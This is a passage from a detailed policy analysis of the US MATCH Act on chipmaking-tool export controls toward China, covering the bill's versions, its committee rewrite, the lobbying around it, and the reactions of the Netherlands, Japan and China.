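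Samsung and SK Hynix would keep some access to tools for their Chinese factories. The countrywide ban would not apply to a factory that exists on the date of enactment, as long as a company based outside the countries of concern continues to own and operate it. The exception would end if Samsung sold its factory to a Chinese buyer, and any new factory Samsung built in China could not receive covered tools.

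The exception does not limit Samsung to its current capacity or technology, but BIS could continue its policy of not licensing expansion or upgrades.

### Differences between the House and Senate bills

The two bills share a structure, but the Senate version leaves more room for negotiation with allies.

| | House bill, H.R. 8170 | Senate bill, S. 4281 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese output needed to take a tool off the list | "High volume," with no figure | Enough to meet 75% of current demand from all countries of concern |
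| Chinese quality needed | Comparable to the market leader's product | The same, judged by whether advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be at least as willing to use the tool |
| Report on allies | One certification that all have acted, or a list of those that have not | A separate certification for each country |
| Condition for US controls on an ally's tools | The agencies cannot certify that all allies have acted | The agencies certify that the country has not acted, that diplomacy has failed and that delay would harm national security |
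| Incentives for allies | Agencies assess "incentives" | Agencies assess "positive incentives," and a non-binding statement calls a negotiated agreement the best path |
| Effect of the waiver | Appears to delay the new controls on American tools as well | Delays only the certification on allies |
| New foreign-owned factory in China making advanced chips | Covered factory | Not a covered factory on that ground, but still under the countrywide ban |
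| Factory that a named company used to own | Covered | Not covered on that ground |
| Who writes the rules | BIS and State jointly | Commerce, in consultation with State |
| Expiry | After five years | None |

The biggest practical difference between the House and Senate bills may be what triggers US controls. The House bill imposes them unless State and BIS can certify that every ally has acted, while the Senate bill requires the agencies to first declare that diplomacy with a particular country has failed. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute with the Netherlands could put off that declaration. It would miss a legal deadline, but it would not yet be required to control Dutch tools.

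The House bill could also penalise an ally that had complied. If the Netherlands adopted every control but Japan refused, the United States would extend its export controls only to Japanese tools. But it would also have to require licences for "all servicing" at covered factories, including work by Dutch engineers. The Senate bill limits the servicing rule to items from the country that has failed to act.

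The Senate's waiver delays only the certification on allies, so American toolmakers would face the new controls from day 150, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors could have until day 240 or later. For those three months, the bill would widen the disparity that its sponsors wanted to remove.

### One Dutch scanner under the bill

Suppose ASML wants to sell an NXT:1980i scanner to a Chinese company that makes 28-nanometre chips. The buyer is not on the Entity List and has no connection to the five named companies. The scanner costs $60 million and contains $12 million of controlled American parts.

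Before the law, ASML needs a licence from the Dutch government, which approves some sales of this model for making older chips. It does not need a US licence. American parts make up less than 25% of the scanner's value, and the stricter US rules do not apply because the factory makes only older chips and its owner has no Footnote 5 marking. *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026) described ASML's immersion machine exports at this stage as "only partially curbed."

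On day 1, the sale is still legal, and ASML can deliver the scanner if it has a Dutch licence. American diplomats start pressing the Dutch government to stop such sales. By day 60, the scanner is on the list of covered equipment, but the listing has no immediate effect on the sale.

On day 151, the outcome depends on whether the Dutch government has adopted a countrywide ban. If it has, it refuses the licence and the United States does not need to act. If it has not, and there is no waiver, State and BIS must report this to Congress and the United States must write its own rule. ASML can still deliver under a Dutch licence until that rule takes effect. After that, because the scanner contains American parts, ASML also needs an American licence, which BIS must refuse. With a waiver, the process could start as late as day 240.

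The new countrywide ban would not, at any stage, stop the sale of the same scanner to SK Hynix's existing factory in China. If the scanner were going to SMIC, the American rule would also block spare parts and advice.

The delay gives Chinese companies time to buy more scanners. At the 2024 rate of 90 immersion scanners a year, they would receive about 37 more in 150 days, or 59 in 240. The actual numbers might be lower because ASML's business in China has shrunk since 2024, but the prospect of a ban would encourage customers to order early.

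The bills define countrywide controls to include servicing, as Ricketts's office confirmed in its summary. Once the ban took effect, ASML could no longer maintain a scanner delivered on day 1, even if the factory had bought it legally and used it only for 28-nanometre chips. This makes stockpiling less attractive and the bill much more disruptive for factories making older chips than a ban on new sales alone would be.

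On 21 April, Moolenaar wrote to Secretary Rubio about reports that ASML planned to start shipping certain advanced lithography systems to China by the end of 2026, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026). He asked Rubio to raise the matter with the Dutch. The MATCH Act could have compelled action by the end of the year only if Congress had enacted it by early August, because otherwise the 150-day period would have run into 2027.

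### The case for putting the controls in law

Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (2026) reported that the bill was meant to hold companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron to the tougher rules that already bind their American competitors. Ricketts complained that the status quo "puts American companies last" and called the existing rules a patchwork that Beijing "easily bypasses using front companies." BIS could fix both problems without Congress, since it already has the power to impose countrywide controls and end the exemption for allies. The sponsors therefore also needed a reason to take the decision away from BIS.

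Kim said a law would show the world that American export controls are "enduring." BIS can tighten or relax its rules whenever an administration likes, but Tom's Hardware noted that relaxing the MATCH Act's core restrictions would take another act of Congress. Allied governments and Chinese buyers have good reason to wait if they expect the next president or trade deal to remove a control. Kim's argument fits his own bill better than the House version, which would expire after five years.

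Events since 2025 support the sponsors' case for writing the controls into statute. The administration traded away the affiliates rule and the licence requirement for chip design software, but it could not do the same with statutory controls on immersion scanners. The Act would also rule out licences to supply SMIC like those the Select Committee uncovered.

Supporters outside Congress emphasised bargaining power. In an endorsement published by Baumgartner's office, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation described the bill as a simple rule: allies match US controls, or the United States closes the loopholes itself. A threat written into law is more credible than one that depends on a president who may not want a dispute with the Dutch government. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) called it "prudent" to work with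 allies first and impose controls on their companies second. FDD also supported tighter controls but wanted Washington to seek cooperation first and use unilateral measures only as a last resort.

In endorsing the bill, McGuire said that chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China, Japan's second largest and the United States' third largest. Both sides can use these rankings. They show how much China still buys from abroad, but also that the bill would require the Dutch to give up more than the Americans would.

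### The case for leaving the decisions to BIS

CSIS made the fullest argument against a legal mandate. The Netherlands and Japan have preferred to restrict sales quietly, and a deadline set by a foreign legislature would make that politically harder. New controls would also need lengthy legislative work in both countries. CSIS warned that a mandate would limit the administration's flexibility while it was trying to preserve its détente with China, though many of the bill's supporters would see that limit as an advantage.

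Judging by earlier allied controls, 150 days is very little time. Japan's licensing rule took effect about nine months after the US rule of October 2022, and the Dutch rule took nearly eleven. When BIS added the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i to its countrywide controls in October 2023, the Dutch government took eleven months to bring them under its own licensing. All three cases took longer than the 240 days available with a waiver, although no US law was pressuring the allies to act quickly. Once the US list is complete, the allies would have only 90 days, or 180 with the waiver, before the deadline.

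The "same practical effect" clause partly addresses CSIS's concern about quiet cooperation. The Dutch government could refuse licences for immersion scanners without announcing a new policy or naming China. But State and BIS would still have to certify to Congress that it was doing so, which would make the arrangement hard to keep quiet.

CSIS also doubted that BIS could carry out the negotiations. It reported that the agency had restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings, cut back staff contact with foreign governments and lost experienced negotiators. The bills would also give officials 60 days to compare Chinese and foreign versions of every important chipmaking tool and component, and to identify the factories of the named companies, every Chinese toolmaker and all their business partners. Neither bill provides money or staff for this work.

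Agency rules are also easier to correct than laws. In December 2024, for example, BIS relaxed its controls on seven kinds of equipment and tightened its definition of advanced DRAM. If Congress fixed the list of tools by law, BIS could still add new ones but could not remove an immersion scanner, even if the ban did more harm than good. The Senate bill preserves the Commerce Department's existing authority to control exports, but that clause seems meant to let BIS go further than the MATCH Act and would probably not allow it to do less.

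Officials would still have considerable discretion. They would judge whether a Chinese tool was good enough, whether an ally's policy had the same practical effect as a ban, and whether the ally's progress justified a waiver. An administration determined to protect its truce with Beijing could make each of these judgments leniently.

It could also miss the deadlines. Neither bill sets a penalty for this, and a lawsuit would be unlikely to help. The House bill adopts a section of the 2018 export control law that exempts BIS's decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and from most court review. Congress would have to enforce its timetable through hearings, budgets and further legislation.

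## The rewritten bill and the House committee vote

Baumgartner rewrote the MATCH Act before the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on it on 22 April. Karen Freifeld of Reuters, who saw the new draft on 16 April, reported that the first version had upset toolmakers in the United States and abroad and that one expert had called it a "runaway train." The first version would have pushed allies to match existing US controls and created new ones for American companies.

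Baumgartner's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) kept the central threat to impose US controls on allies' companies but changed the deadline, the licensing standard and the list of targets.

| | Bill as introduced in the House | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Officials identify the tools and factories covered | Day 60 | Day 90 |
| Officials report on talks with allies | Day 90 | Day 120 |
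| Deadline for allies, and for new controls on American tools | Day 150 | Day 240 |
| Longest waiver | 90 days | 60 days |
| Latest deadline for allies | Day 240 | Day 300 |
| Licences to ship covered tools, or to supply covered factories | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at covered factories | Policy of denial | Licence required |
| Immersion scanners | All covered | All covered |
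| Cryogenic etching tools | All covered | Not named |
| Companies covered whatever their factories make | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong and all Chinese toolmakers | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, where US restrictions already applied on 1 January 2026, and all Chinese toolmakers |

Baumgartner's rewrite contains neither the 150-day deadline nor the five named chipmakers. Some descriptions of it are out of date, including a Tom's Hardware report that both had survived. The deadline remained in the Senate bill, which the rewrite did not affect.

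### More time and more discretion

The first version gave allies 90 days to act after US officials finished their list, or 180 days with the waiver. The substitute gives them 150 days, or 210 with the waiver. Judging by how long each took to follow the US rule of October 2022, Japan could meet a 300-day deadline but the Netherlands would miss it.

The rewritten bill would also give Chinese buyers more time. At the 2024 rate of 90 immersion scanners a year, they would receive about 59 before the ordinary deadline and 74 before the extended one, up from 37 and 59 under the first version.

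The presumption of denial restores some discretion to officials. BIS already presumes denial for most of the advanced tools under its countrywide controls, so on this point the substitute calls for allies to match U.S. policy rather than go further.

Baumgartner's text is less clear about servicing. It requires a licence to service anything at a covered factory, and to service chokepoint equipment almost anywhere in China, but the operative clauses do not tell officials how to judge the applications. Officials would also have to certify to Congress each year that they review servicing applications "under the same standard," and the preceding clause sets a presumption of denial for shipments. That could mean a presumption of denial for servicing as well, or only that Washington and its allies must treat applications alike. ASML would expect to lose most of its work maintaining installed scanners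 in China under the first reading, but could hope to keep most of it under the second.

The substitute is similarly inconsistent about allies. It calls for them to presume denial for shipments to covered factories, but directs the Commerce Department to adopt controls "prohibiting" such shipments from any country that fails to comply. This may be a deliberate penalty or wording left over from the stricter first draft.

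### The tools and factories that remained

Removing cryogenic etching tools from the bill's countrywide controls helped Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, but the concession is limited because BIS already restricts such tools for factories that make advanced-node chips. Officials could also add them back if their review found that China could not make comparable machines in volume.

Officials would use the review to decide much of what the first bill had fixed in law. They would have to consider several kinds of component, including electrostatic chucks, deep ultraviolet light sources, optics, lasers and the radio-frequency generators that power the plasma in an etcher. If they left one of these off the list, they would have to explain why and certify that the government had no information suggesting it belonged there. Companies could submit evidence confidentially.

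The rewritten bill would still automatically cover some equipment, including everything in 3B001 and 3B002 and any tool that already needs a licence for all of China under a presumption of denial, whether the United States or an ally imposes the requirement. Of the seven kinds of tool that BIS moved to the looser 3B993 category in December 2024, only immersion scanners would automatically return to countrywide control.

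Baumgartner removed every company name from the bill, including those in the introductory statement. The bill now covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC only through its reference to the 2023 defence act, and it still covers Chinese toolmakers as a group.

The rewritten bill covers Huawei's and Hua Hong's factories only if they make advanced-node chips. This would exempt most of Hua Hong's older plants, but not the 7-nanometre line that Reuters reported in March. Baumgartner also dropped the clauses on business partners, former owners and factories working at a listed company's direction.

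The wording leaves some doubt about whether the substitute covers all of CXMT's factories. It applies to the factories of "any entity" identified in the 2023 act "that is restricted" by US controls on users or end uses. If "restricted" describes the company, restrictions on part of CXMT could bring in all its factories, but if it describes the factory, only the restricted sites count. Freifeld read the draft the second way, as applying to facilities that Washington bars from using American tools. CXMT was not on the Entity List, and US rules restricted only its advanced facilities, so the interpretation could determine whether foreign companies may supply its older ones.

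The rewrite is stricter in one respect. The first bill let BIS change the definition of an advanced-node chip, while the substitute fixes it as it stood on 1 January 2026. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the bill's two main goals as preserving existing controls and getting allies to match them. Freezing the definition helps preserve existing controls, but it would also prevent BIS from updating the bill's threshold if Chinese companies designed chips to avoid it, as memory makers could under the older DRAM definition.

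### The overlay clause and the NXT:1965i

Baumgartner's substitute covers immersion scanners by citing one line of the US control list. It uses the description of a scanner in category 3B993 but leaves out the overlay limits, so it covers every modern immersion scanner, regardless of its accuracy, and no dry DUV scanners.

ASML's NXT:1965i chipmaking scanner shows why the clause matters. In a letter to Secretary of State Rubio dated 20 April, which the House Select Committee on China published the next day, John Moolenaar warned of "another H20 moment." The H20 was an AI chip that Nvidia designed for China to fall just below the limits in US export rules. Moolenaar accused ASML of doing the same by reviving the machine, a discontinued model that current Dutch controls did not cover.

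He wrote that ASML planned to start shipping the machine to China as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, and that some of the machines would go to advanced factories that support Huawei's AI chip production. His source for the plan was an Investing.com article about an analyst's forecasts, so the letter is weak evidence of what ASML had decided or who the customers were.

The regulatory gap is easier to confirm. Dutch licensing of immersion scanners covers overlays up to 2.40 nanometres, so a machine rated slightly above that could go to China without a licence. For a pattern with a 38-nanometre pitch made in two exposures, an overlay error of 2.4 nanometres produces gaps of 16.6 and 21.4 nanometres, and an error of 2.5 produces gaps of 16.5 and 21.5. A scanner with the larger error would be almost as useful to a chipmaker but would fall outside the rule.

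The comparison with the H20 is less exact. Nvidia designed a new product to fit the rules, while ASML, by Moolenaar's own account, was bringing back an old one. The letter also quoted ASML's description of the model as a high-productivity immersion tool for volume production "at the sub 20 nm nodes." Moolenaar took this as proof that ASML had designed it for advanced chips. The description does show that the machine can make such chips, but so can many immersion scanners, and Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026) pointed out that these machines also print chips for phones and electric vehicles. ASML declined to comment to Freifeld on the bill.

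At a minimum, Moolenaar wanted the Dutch to treat the NXT:1965i no more leniently than the more capable NXT:1980i, which already needs a Dutch licence. If they refused, he wanted BIS to remove the upper overlay limit from 3B993 and, if necessary, apply the Foreign Direct Product Rule. He asked the State Department for a briefing by 4 May.

Removing the limit might be enough to stop some sales. Dutch licensing protects other ASML machines from the zero de minimis threshold, but the NXT:1965i would lose that protection as a 3B993 scanner that the Netherlands does not control. A single controlled American part would then bring it under US law if it was going to an advanced logic factory. The threshold does not apply to memory factories such as those of CXMT, which Moolenaar named as an intended customer. To stop those sales, BIS would have to use the Foreign Direct Product Rule and end the Dutch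 exemption.

The MATCH Act could not have replaced these steps. Even if it had become law on the day of the committee vote, the 240 days would have run until 18 December, well after shipments could begin. The act could still have affected the machines later, because ASML would have needed a licence to service them.

### The limit on acting without allies

Section 4, which is new in the substitute, provides that nothing in the bill directs officials to adopt "unilateral controls" if an ally's controls do not have the same practical effect. This mainly protects Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from losing sales to foreign competitors.

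Suppose the review adds a type of etcher that both Lam and Tokyo Electron sell, and Japan declines to restrict it. Another clause requires the Commerce Department to control Lam's machine by day 240. The department must also extend US controls to Tokyo Electron's machine, but the bill sets no deadline for that. Section 4 gives Lam grounds to argue that the department does not have to stop Lam's sales until it can stop Tokyo Electron's.

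A second clause limits the waiver for the same reason. Like the Senate's waiver, this one delays only the certification of allied controls, so by itself it could put American companies under new restrictions 60 days before their rivals. Baumgartner's clause therefore bars the Commerce Department from using the waiver in a way that would harm American companies' technology leadership relative to companies from allied countries.

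Neither clause removes existing restrictions or prevents BIS from adding new ones under its other powers. Section 4 only specifies what the MATCH Act does not require. It could also weaken the threat to allies, since a government that refused to cooperate might hope American companies would use the clause to resist tighter US controls.

Foreign toolmakers would still face a direct threat. When BIS extended US controls to them, it would have to send their chief executives letters setting out the new legal obligations and the penalties for violations.

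The rewrite moved most of the bill's new burden onto companies outside the United States. American companies do not make immersion scanners. They already need licences for the tools in 3B001 and 3B002, and they already face restrictions on supplying and servicing the most advanced Chinese factories. Their main new risk is that officials will add more tools after the review.

### Who lobbied, and for what

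Micron, the largest American memory chipmaker, was a driving force behind the bill, according to Freifeld's sources in *Micron pushes US Congress to crack down on chip tool sales*. Its representatives talked to lawmakers throughout the drafting. In March its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, met behind closed doors with members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, the two panels responsible for the bills.

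Micron is the world's third-largest memory maker, behind Samsung and SK Hynix, and its Chinese competitors CXMT and YMTC are growing quickly. It told lawmakers that China could come to dominate memory as it has solar energy, and that this was a national security issue. Micron also has a commercial interest in the bill, which would make it harder for CXMT and YMTC to buy and maintain equipment. The substitute still covered both companies but dropped the blanket coverage of Hua Hong and Huawei, which do not compete with Micron in the same way. The change fits Micron's interests, but that does not show that Micron asked for it.

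The company also matters to several sponsors' states. It is headquartered in Idaho, which Senator Jim Risch represents, and is building a very large factory in New York, the home state of Senator Chuck Schumer and two original House co-sponsors, John Mannion and Josh Riley.

Lam Research, Applied Materials, KLA and Tokyo Electron were also lobbying on the bill, according to one of Freifeld's sources. The three American companies earned a combined $19 billion in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, even though direct shipments from the United States to China fell 34%. They had reason to oppose new limits on their own sales and to welcome equal limits on their rivals, and the substitute largely served both interests. In April the Commerce Department posted photographs of ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, meeting Secretary Lutnick.

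SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, takes the general position that export controls should be narrow and "applied multilaterally to minimize global market distortions." It opposes unilateral US restrictions. Baumgartner's rewrite moved toward that position by shortening the list of tools and allowing more time for diplomacy, but it kept unilateral controls on foreign companies as the final step.

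TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* likewise says that equipment suppliers opposed the first version before the revision appeared. Neither TrendForce nor Freifeld attributes particular changes to particular companies. Lam and Tokyo Electron are the most likely to benefit from the changes on cryogenic tools, ASML and Tokyo Electron from those on servicing, and the American toolmakers from Section 4. The longer deadline helps allied governments as well as their companies.

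American toolmakers' strongest complaint was that ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service machines at advanced Chinese factories. ChinaTalk says this work brings in as much as 25% of an allied company's income. That seems too high for servicing in China alone, since machines and services together in China made up only about 30% of ASML's 2025 revenue. But American and allied companies are treated differently, and a licence requirement without a clear policy of refusing applications might not change that.

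In July, after the MATCH Act was rewritten, there was still "significant opposition in the tech industry" to it and two other export control bills, according to a news report posted by the Office of Sen. Banks (2026).

### The vote on 22 April

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8, according to its *4/22/2026 Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). Members used the substitute as their starting text and changed it by adopting one further amendment from Baumgartner by voice vote. Representative Perry offered an amendment but withdrew it. The summary does not describe either amendment, name the eight opponents or give their reasons.

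Chairman Brian Mast and Baumgartner explained their support in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). Mast said that without these tools "China can't make their own chips" and probably would not be able to for years. That is too strong for the whole industry but closer to the truth for advanced chips. Baumgartner said he wanted America and its allies to "move in lockstep."

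The MATCH Act was one of 22 bills the committee approved that day, most of them on export controls. Ten passed with no votes against, so the eight votes against Baumgartner's bill probably did not reflect opposition to export controls in general. Only two bills drew more votes against. One, on exports of synthetic biology information, passed 30 to 14. The other, which would let the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy propose export rules to an interagency review board, passed 25 to 19.

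Several of the others addressed problems that had come up during the debate over chipmaking tools:

- H.R. 4505, from Sydney Kamlager-Dove, would station more export control officers abroad. It passed 41 to 3.
- H.R. 7003 would make it easier for BIS to hire technical experts, as Kevin Wolf had urged in November. It passed 42 to 2.
- H.R. 6322 would reward and protect whistleblowers who report violations, one of the Select Committee's recommendations. It passed 43 to 1.
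- H.R. 8287, from Greg Stanton, would require a State Department report on how well semiconductor controls against China have worked. It passed 43 to 0.

A committee staff member told Freifeld that the package was the biggest legislative push on export controls since the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Kate Koren, who had left BIS earlier in the year and joined CSIS, saw it as reflecting "a pretty strong bipartisan consensus" that BIS had not been functioning as it should.

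## How the Netherlands, Japan, China and the toolmakers responded

ASML, the main seller of the disputed immersion scanners, had the most to lose from the rewritten bill, which the Dutch government was still trying to stop in early December.

### The Dutch objection

In Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma (2026), *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, a set of parliamentary questions and answers dated 12 May, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said each country was responsible for its own export controls, so the Netherlands opposed any US law that reached across its border. He shared the general concern about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology, but described the Dutch approach as "surgical" and aimed at specific security risks. He added that broad restrictions could cut chip companies' revenue and make trade and investment less predictable.

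His second argument was legal. Dutch officials work under the EU's regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. According to Sjoerdsma, under this regulation controls do not single out countries, officials judge each application on its merits, and an export control is not an export ban. The MATCH Act, by contrast, calls for a countrywide control under which officials refuse applications by default.

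The legal obstacle is limited because a case-by-case system can produce the same result as a ban. The Dutch government has kept every EUV machine out of China since 2019 without a law that names China. But matching a broader ban would remove its freedom to approve exceptions, such as the sale of an NXT:1980i scanner to a factory that makes older chips, and it wants to protect that trade.

Sjoerdsma also told parliament that, under the rewritten House bill, officials would have to presume denial when companies applied to service machines already in China. The bill is unclear on this point, and his reading is the stricter of the two possible ones. When asked whether this would force ASML to break its contracts, he said only that the effect would depend on the detailed rules and any exceptions.

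### The June visit and Pax Silica

On 23 June Sjoerdsma met Commerce Secretary Lutnick and members of Congress in Washington. He told Bloomberg that it was "exceptional" for him to take such concerns to Congress; The Star carried the interview in *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026). NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) quoted his main argument: "Export control simply works best when countries cooperate out of conviction."

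The Dutch and US governments had already agreed to keep the ASML tools needed for AI chips out of China, Sterling and Alper reported for Reuters in *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*. The remaining dispute is over whether ASML may sell and service some less advanced equipment there.

Lutnick had raised tensions a week earlier. According to NL Times, Bloomberg reported that he had accused ASML of getting around the restrictions and said that one of its most sophisticated machines had reached China. ASML denied it. If true, the accusation would badly weaken the Dutch claim that existing controls are strict enough.

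On the same trip, Sjoerdsma signed the declaration of Pax Silica, a US-led group of allies that coordinates supply chains for AI, chips, critical minerals and energy. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) describes the group's purpose as helping allies depend less on China. The Dutch had taken part since the launch in December 2025, when van Gerven's *The Netherlands joins US-led push to secure AI and chip supply chains* (2025) already counted them as members. The June signature made their membership formal. Japan and South Korea are also members, and Taiwan has endorsed the group without signing.

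The EU followed on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The EU and the Dutch government both gave secure supplies as a reason for joining. The Dutch government also said, in *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026), that membership would help the country keep its leading role in the chip industry. Membership does not settle what ASML may sell to China. But the Netherlands joined an American project to reduce dependence on China while fighting an American bill with a related aim, which fits Sjoerdsma's claim that he objected to the compulsion.

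### The campaign in November and December

The Dutch became blunter in the autumn, as US lawmakers tried to attach the bill to the annual defence act. The foreign ministry told POLITICO that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far." Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, reported that he was working closely with Brussels and that the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass.

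The same day, parliament adopted a motion asking Congress not to pass the bill "in this form." It was introduced by Michiel Hoogeveen of the right-wing JA21, whose questions Sjoerdsma had answered in May. Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026) lists signatories from parties as far apart as the Socialist Party and JA21. Of the members at the debate, only the one from the far-right PVV did not sign.

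The motion led the parliament's trade committee to write to Congress, an unusual step for a legislature. Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS om ASML te ontzien* (2026) reported the committee's warning that the legislation would replace partnership with coercion. On 4 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten said the cabinet would write to Congress too. He called the bill extremely unwise, and unnecessary given existing rules and agreements, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026).

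Jetten had made the same argument two days earlier in Paris, standing beside President Emmanuel Macron. France also has a large chip industry, as Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026) noted. Jetten said several European countries were ready to act together.

Some of the Dutch resentment concerns the exceptions the United States makes for its own firms. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which summarises reporting by the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, relays critics' complaint that Nvidia is allowed to sell advanced chips to China in return for giving the US government a quarter of the proceeds. The MATCH Act's sponsors could answer that many in Congress also opposed those sales, but the distinction between Congress and the administration does not make a concession to the United States any easier for a Dutch minister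 to defend at home.

### What EU law allows

Members of the Dutch parliament also asked what protection European law could offer. Minister Sjoerdsma replied on 15 June that European law contained several ways to soften the effect of other countries' extraterritorial rules (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*). He would not speculate about using any of them against a bill that Congress might still change or reject.

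Two EU laws fit his description. The Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids European companies from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex, which are mostly US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It would cover the MATCH Act only if the European Commission added the act to the annex. Even then it would give ASML little practical help, because it could not make American suppliers ship the parts that ASML needs to build scanners.

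The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, allows the EU to retaliate when a foreign government uses or threatens restrictions on trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The MATCH Act's deadline comes close to fitting that description. The EU could respond with tariffs or limits on access to public contracts, but only after a qualified majority of member states had agreed that coercion was taking place and negotiations had failed. A government that wanted to deter Congress might find it more useful to threaten this procedure than to use it.

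EU member states make their own decisions on export licences. CSIS pointed out that the EU has no equivalent of BIS with power to enforce controls across its members, and warned that this exposes a single country such as the Netherlands to retaliation. The Dutch government could ask other members for support, but it would still have to grant or refuse ASML's licences itself.

### Japan's position

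The Japanese government's view of the bill is harder to establish. Japan faces the same deadline as the Netherlands and has also joined Pax Silica. In April Hoogeveen asked whether the Netherlands was talking to Japan and others about the bill. Sjoerdsma replied in May that it was in constant contact with other countries that had the technology, but gave no details, citing diplomatic confidentiality.

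Japan's commercial interests are spread across more companies than those of the Netherlands. The Next Web lists Tokyo Electron, Nikon, Canon, Screen Holdings and Advantest as suppliers to Chinese factories. Nikon makes immersion scanners, so the bill would automatically cover some of its products. Tokyo Electron got a larger share of its 2024 revenue from China than ASML did. The bill would end Tokyo Electron's advantage over Lam Research in selling to SMIC.

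The rewrite of the bill helped Tokyo Electron on cryogenic etchers, but the presumption of denial at covered factories would still threaten the company's trade with SMIC and YMTC. CSIS, an American think tank, thought that President Trump's recent comments about Japan had made it politically harder for Tokyo to accept binding new controls.

### The money at stake

According to The Next Web, China provided 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company forecast that this share would fall to about 20% in 2026 even without the MATCH Act. Quell reported the same forecast in late November.

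Other published figures for China's share of ASML's sales differ, partly because they measure different things. CSIS says China accounted for 27% of ASML's revenue in 2025. Bloomberg's figures, published in The Star, cover only new machines. China's share of those sales was 36% in the last quarter of 2025 and 19% in the first quarter of 2026. The 33% may also be a share of machine sales, which exclude revenue from servicing and upgrades.

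IO+ cites an estimate of up to $9 billion in Chinese sales at risk, of which servicing usually accounts for $1 billion to $1.5 billion. Other figures make the total plausible:

- ASML earned €27 billion in China over three years, or an average of €9 billion a year, according to the Dutch broadcaster NOS, which NL Times cited.
- ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were €11.7 billion. A fifth of that, over a full year, would also come to about €9 billion.

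The estimate therefore equals roughly a year of ASML's entire business in China. It is a worst case, because the bill does not automatically cover dry scanners, and existing foreign-owned factories such as Samsung's could still receive equipment. Sjoerdsma told parliament that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all, which could happen if US officials decided dry scanners were chokepoint equipment too.

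New machines make up most of the money, but losing those sales may hurt ASML less than one would expect from the total. The company had a record third quarter while China's share was falling, and its net profit rose from €2.1 billion to €5 billion in a year, as Quell reported. Demand from AI companies has replaced much of the Chinese demand, at least for now.

Servicing is a much smaller business, but a ban on it would have wider effects in China, reaching machines that companies there have already paid for. According to IO+, more than 300 of ASML's DUV machines are running in Chinese factories, which could not easily find another company to service them. The ban would cost ASML $1 billion to $1.5 billion of the $9 billion, and ASML could not move the work to customers elsewhere.

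ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that limits on sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster, according to Stanciuc. John Moolenaar told Het Financieele Dagblad that sales should stop because Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually "push ASML and others out of the market."

The American companies' figures mostly reflect earlier restrictions and changes in demand. According to The Next Web, Applied Materials forecast that it would lose $600 million to $710 million of revenue from China in fiscal 2026. The MATCH Act cannot have caused that loss, because the fiscal year ended in October, before Congress had passed the bill. Lam Research got 43% of its revenue, or $2.28 billion, from China in the first quarter of its fiscal 2026 and expected the share to fall below 30% during 2026.

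Chinese policy also threatens the toolmakers' sales. Since December 2025 China has required chipmakers to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. The Next Web reports an estimate that this puts $18 billion a year of American equipment sales at risk. The three leading American toolmakers earned about $19 billion in China in 2025, so the estimate seems to include nearly all their business there rather than just what they are likely to lose.

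### China's warnings

After the House committee's vote in April, China's Commerce Ministry warned that the legislation would "severely disrupt the international economic and trade order." It said China would take "necessary measures" to protect its companies but announced none, according to The Next Web. When senators moved to add the bill to the defence act in July, the Chinese embassy's spokesman, Liu Chang, said that arbitrary damage to supply chains "serves no one's interest" and urged Washington to respect market forces and free trade rules (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

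Liu argued that governments should leave the existing supply chains alone because companies and markets had created them. That argument is awkward for Beijing, which tells its chipmakers to buy half their tools at home. The warning about disruption is stronger. CSIS said that data centres were forecast to take 70% of the world's memory chips in 2026, and that memory prices had risen by about 90% in the first quarter. If CXMT and YMTC lost deliveries or maintenance from ASML and made fewer chips, buyers outside China would pay more too.

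Reuters reported on 13 May that China had criticised the bill before that month's meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing. Dutch members of parliament cited the article in a question to Sjoerdsma. China's objections may have given the White House a reason to avoid backing the bill, but they also supported the sponsors' argument for taking decisions about the controls away from the president.

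### The means of retaliation

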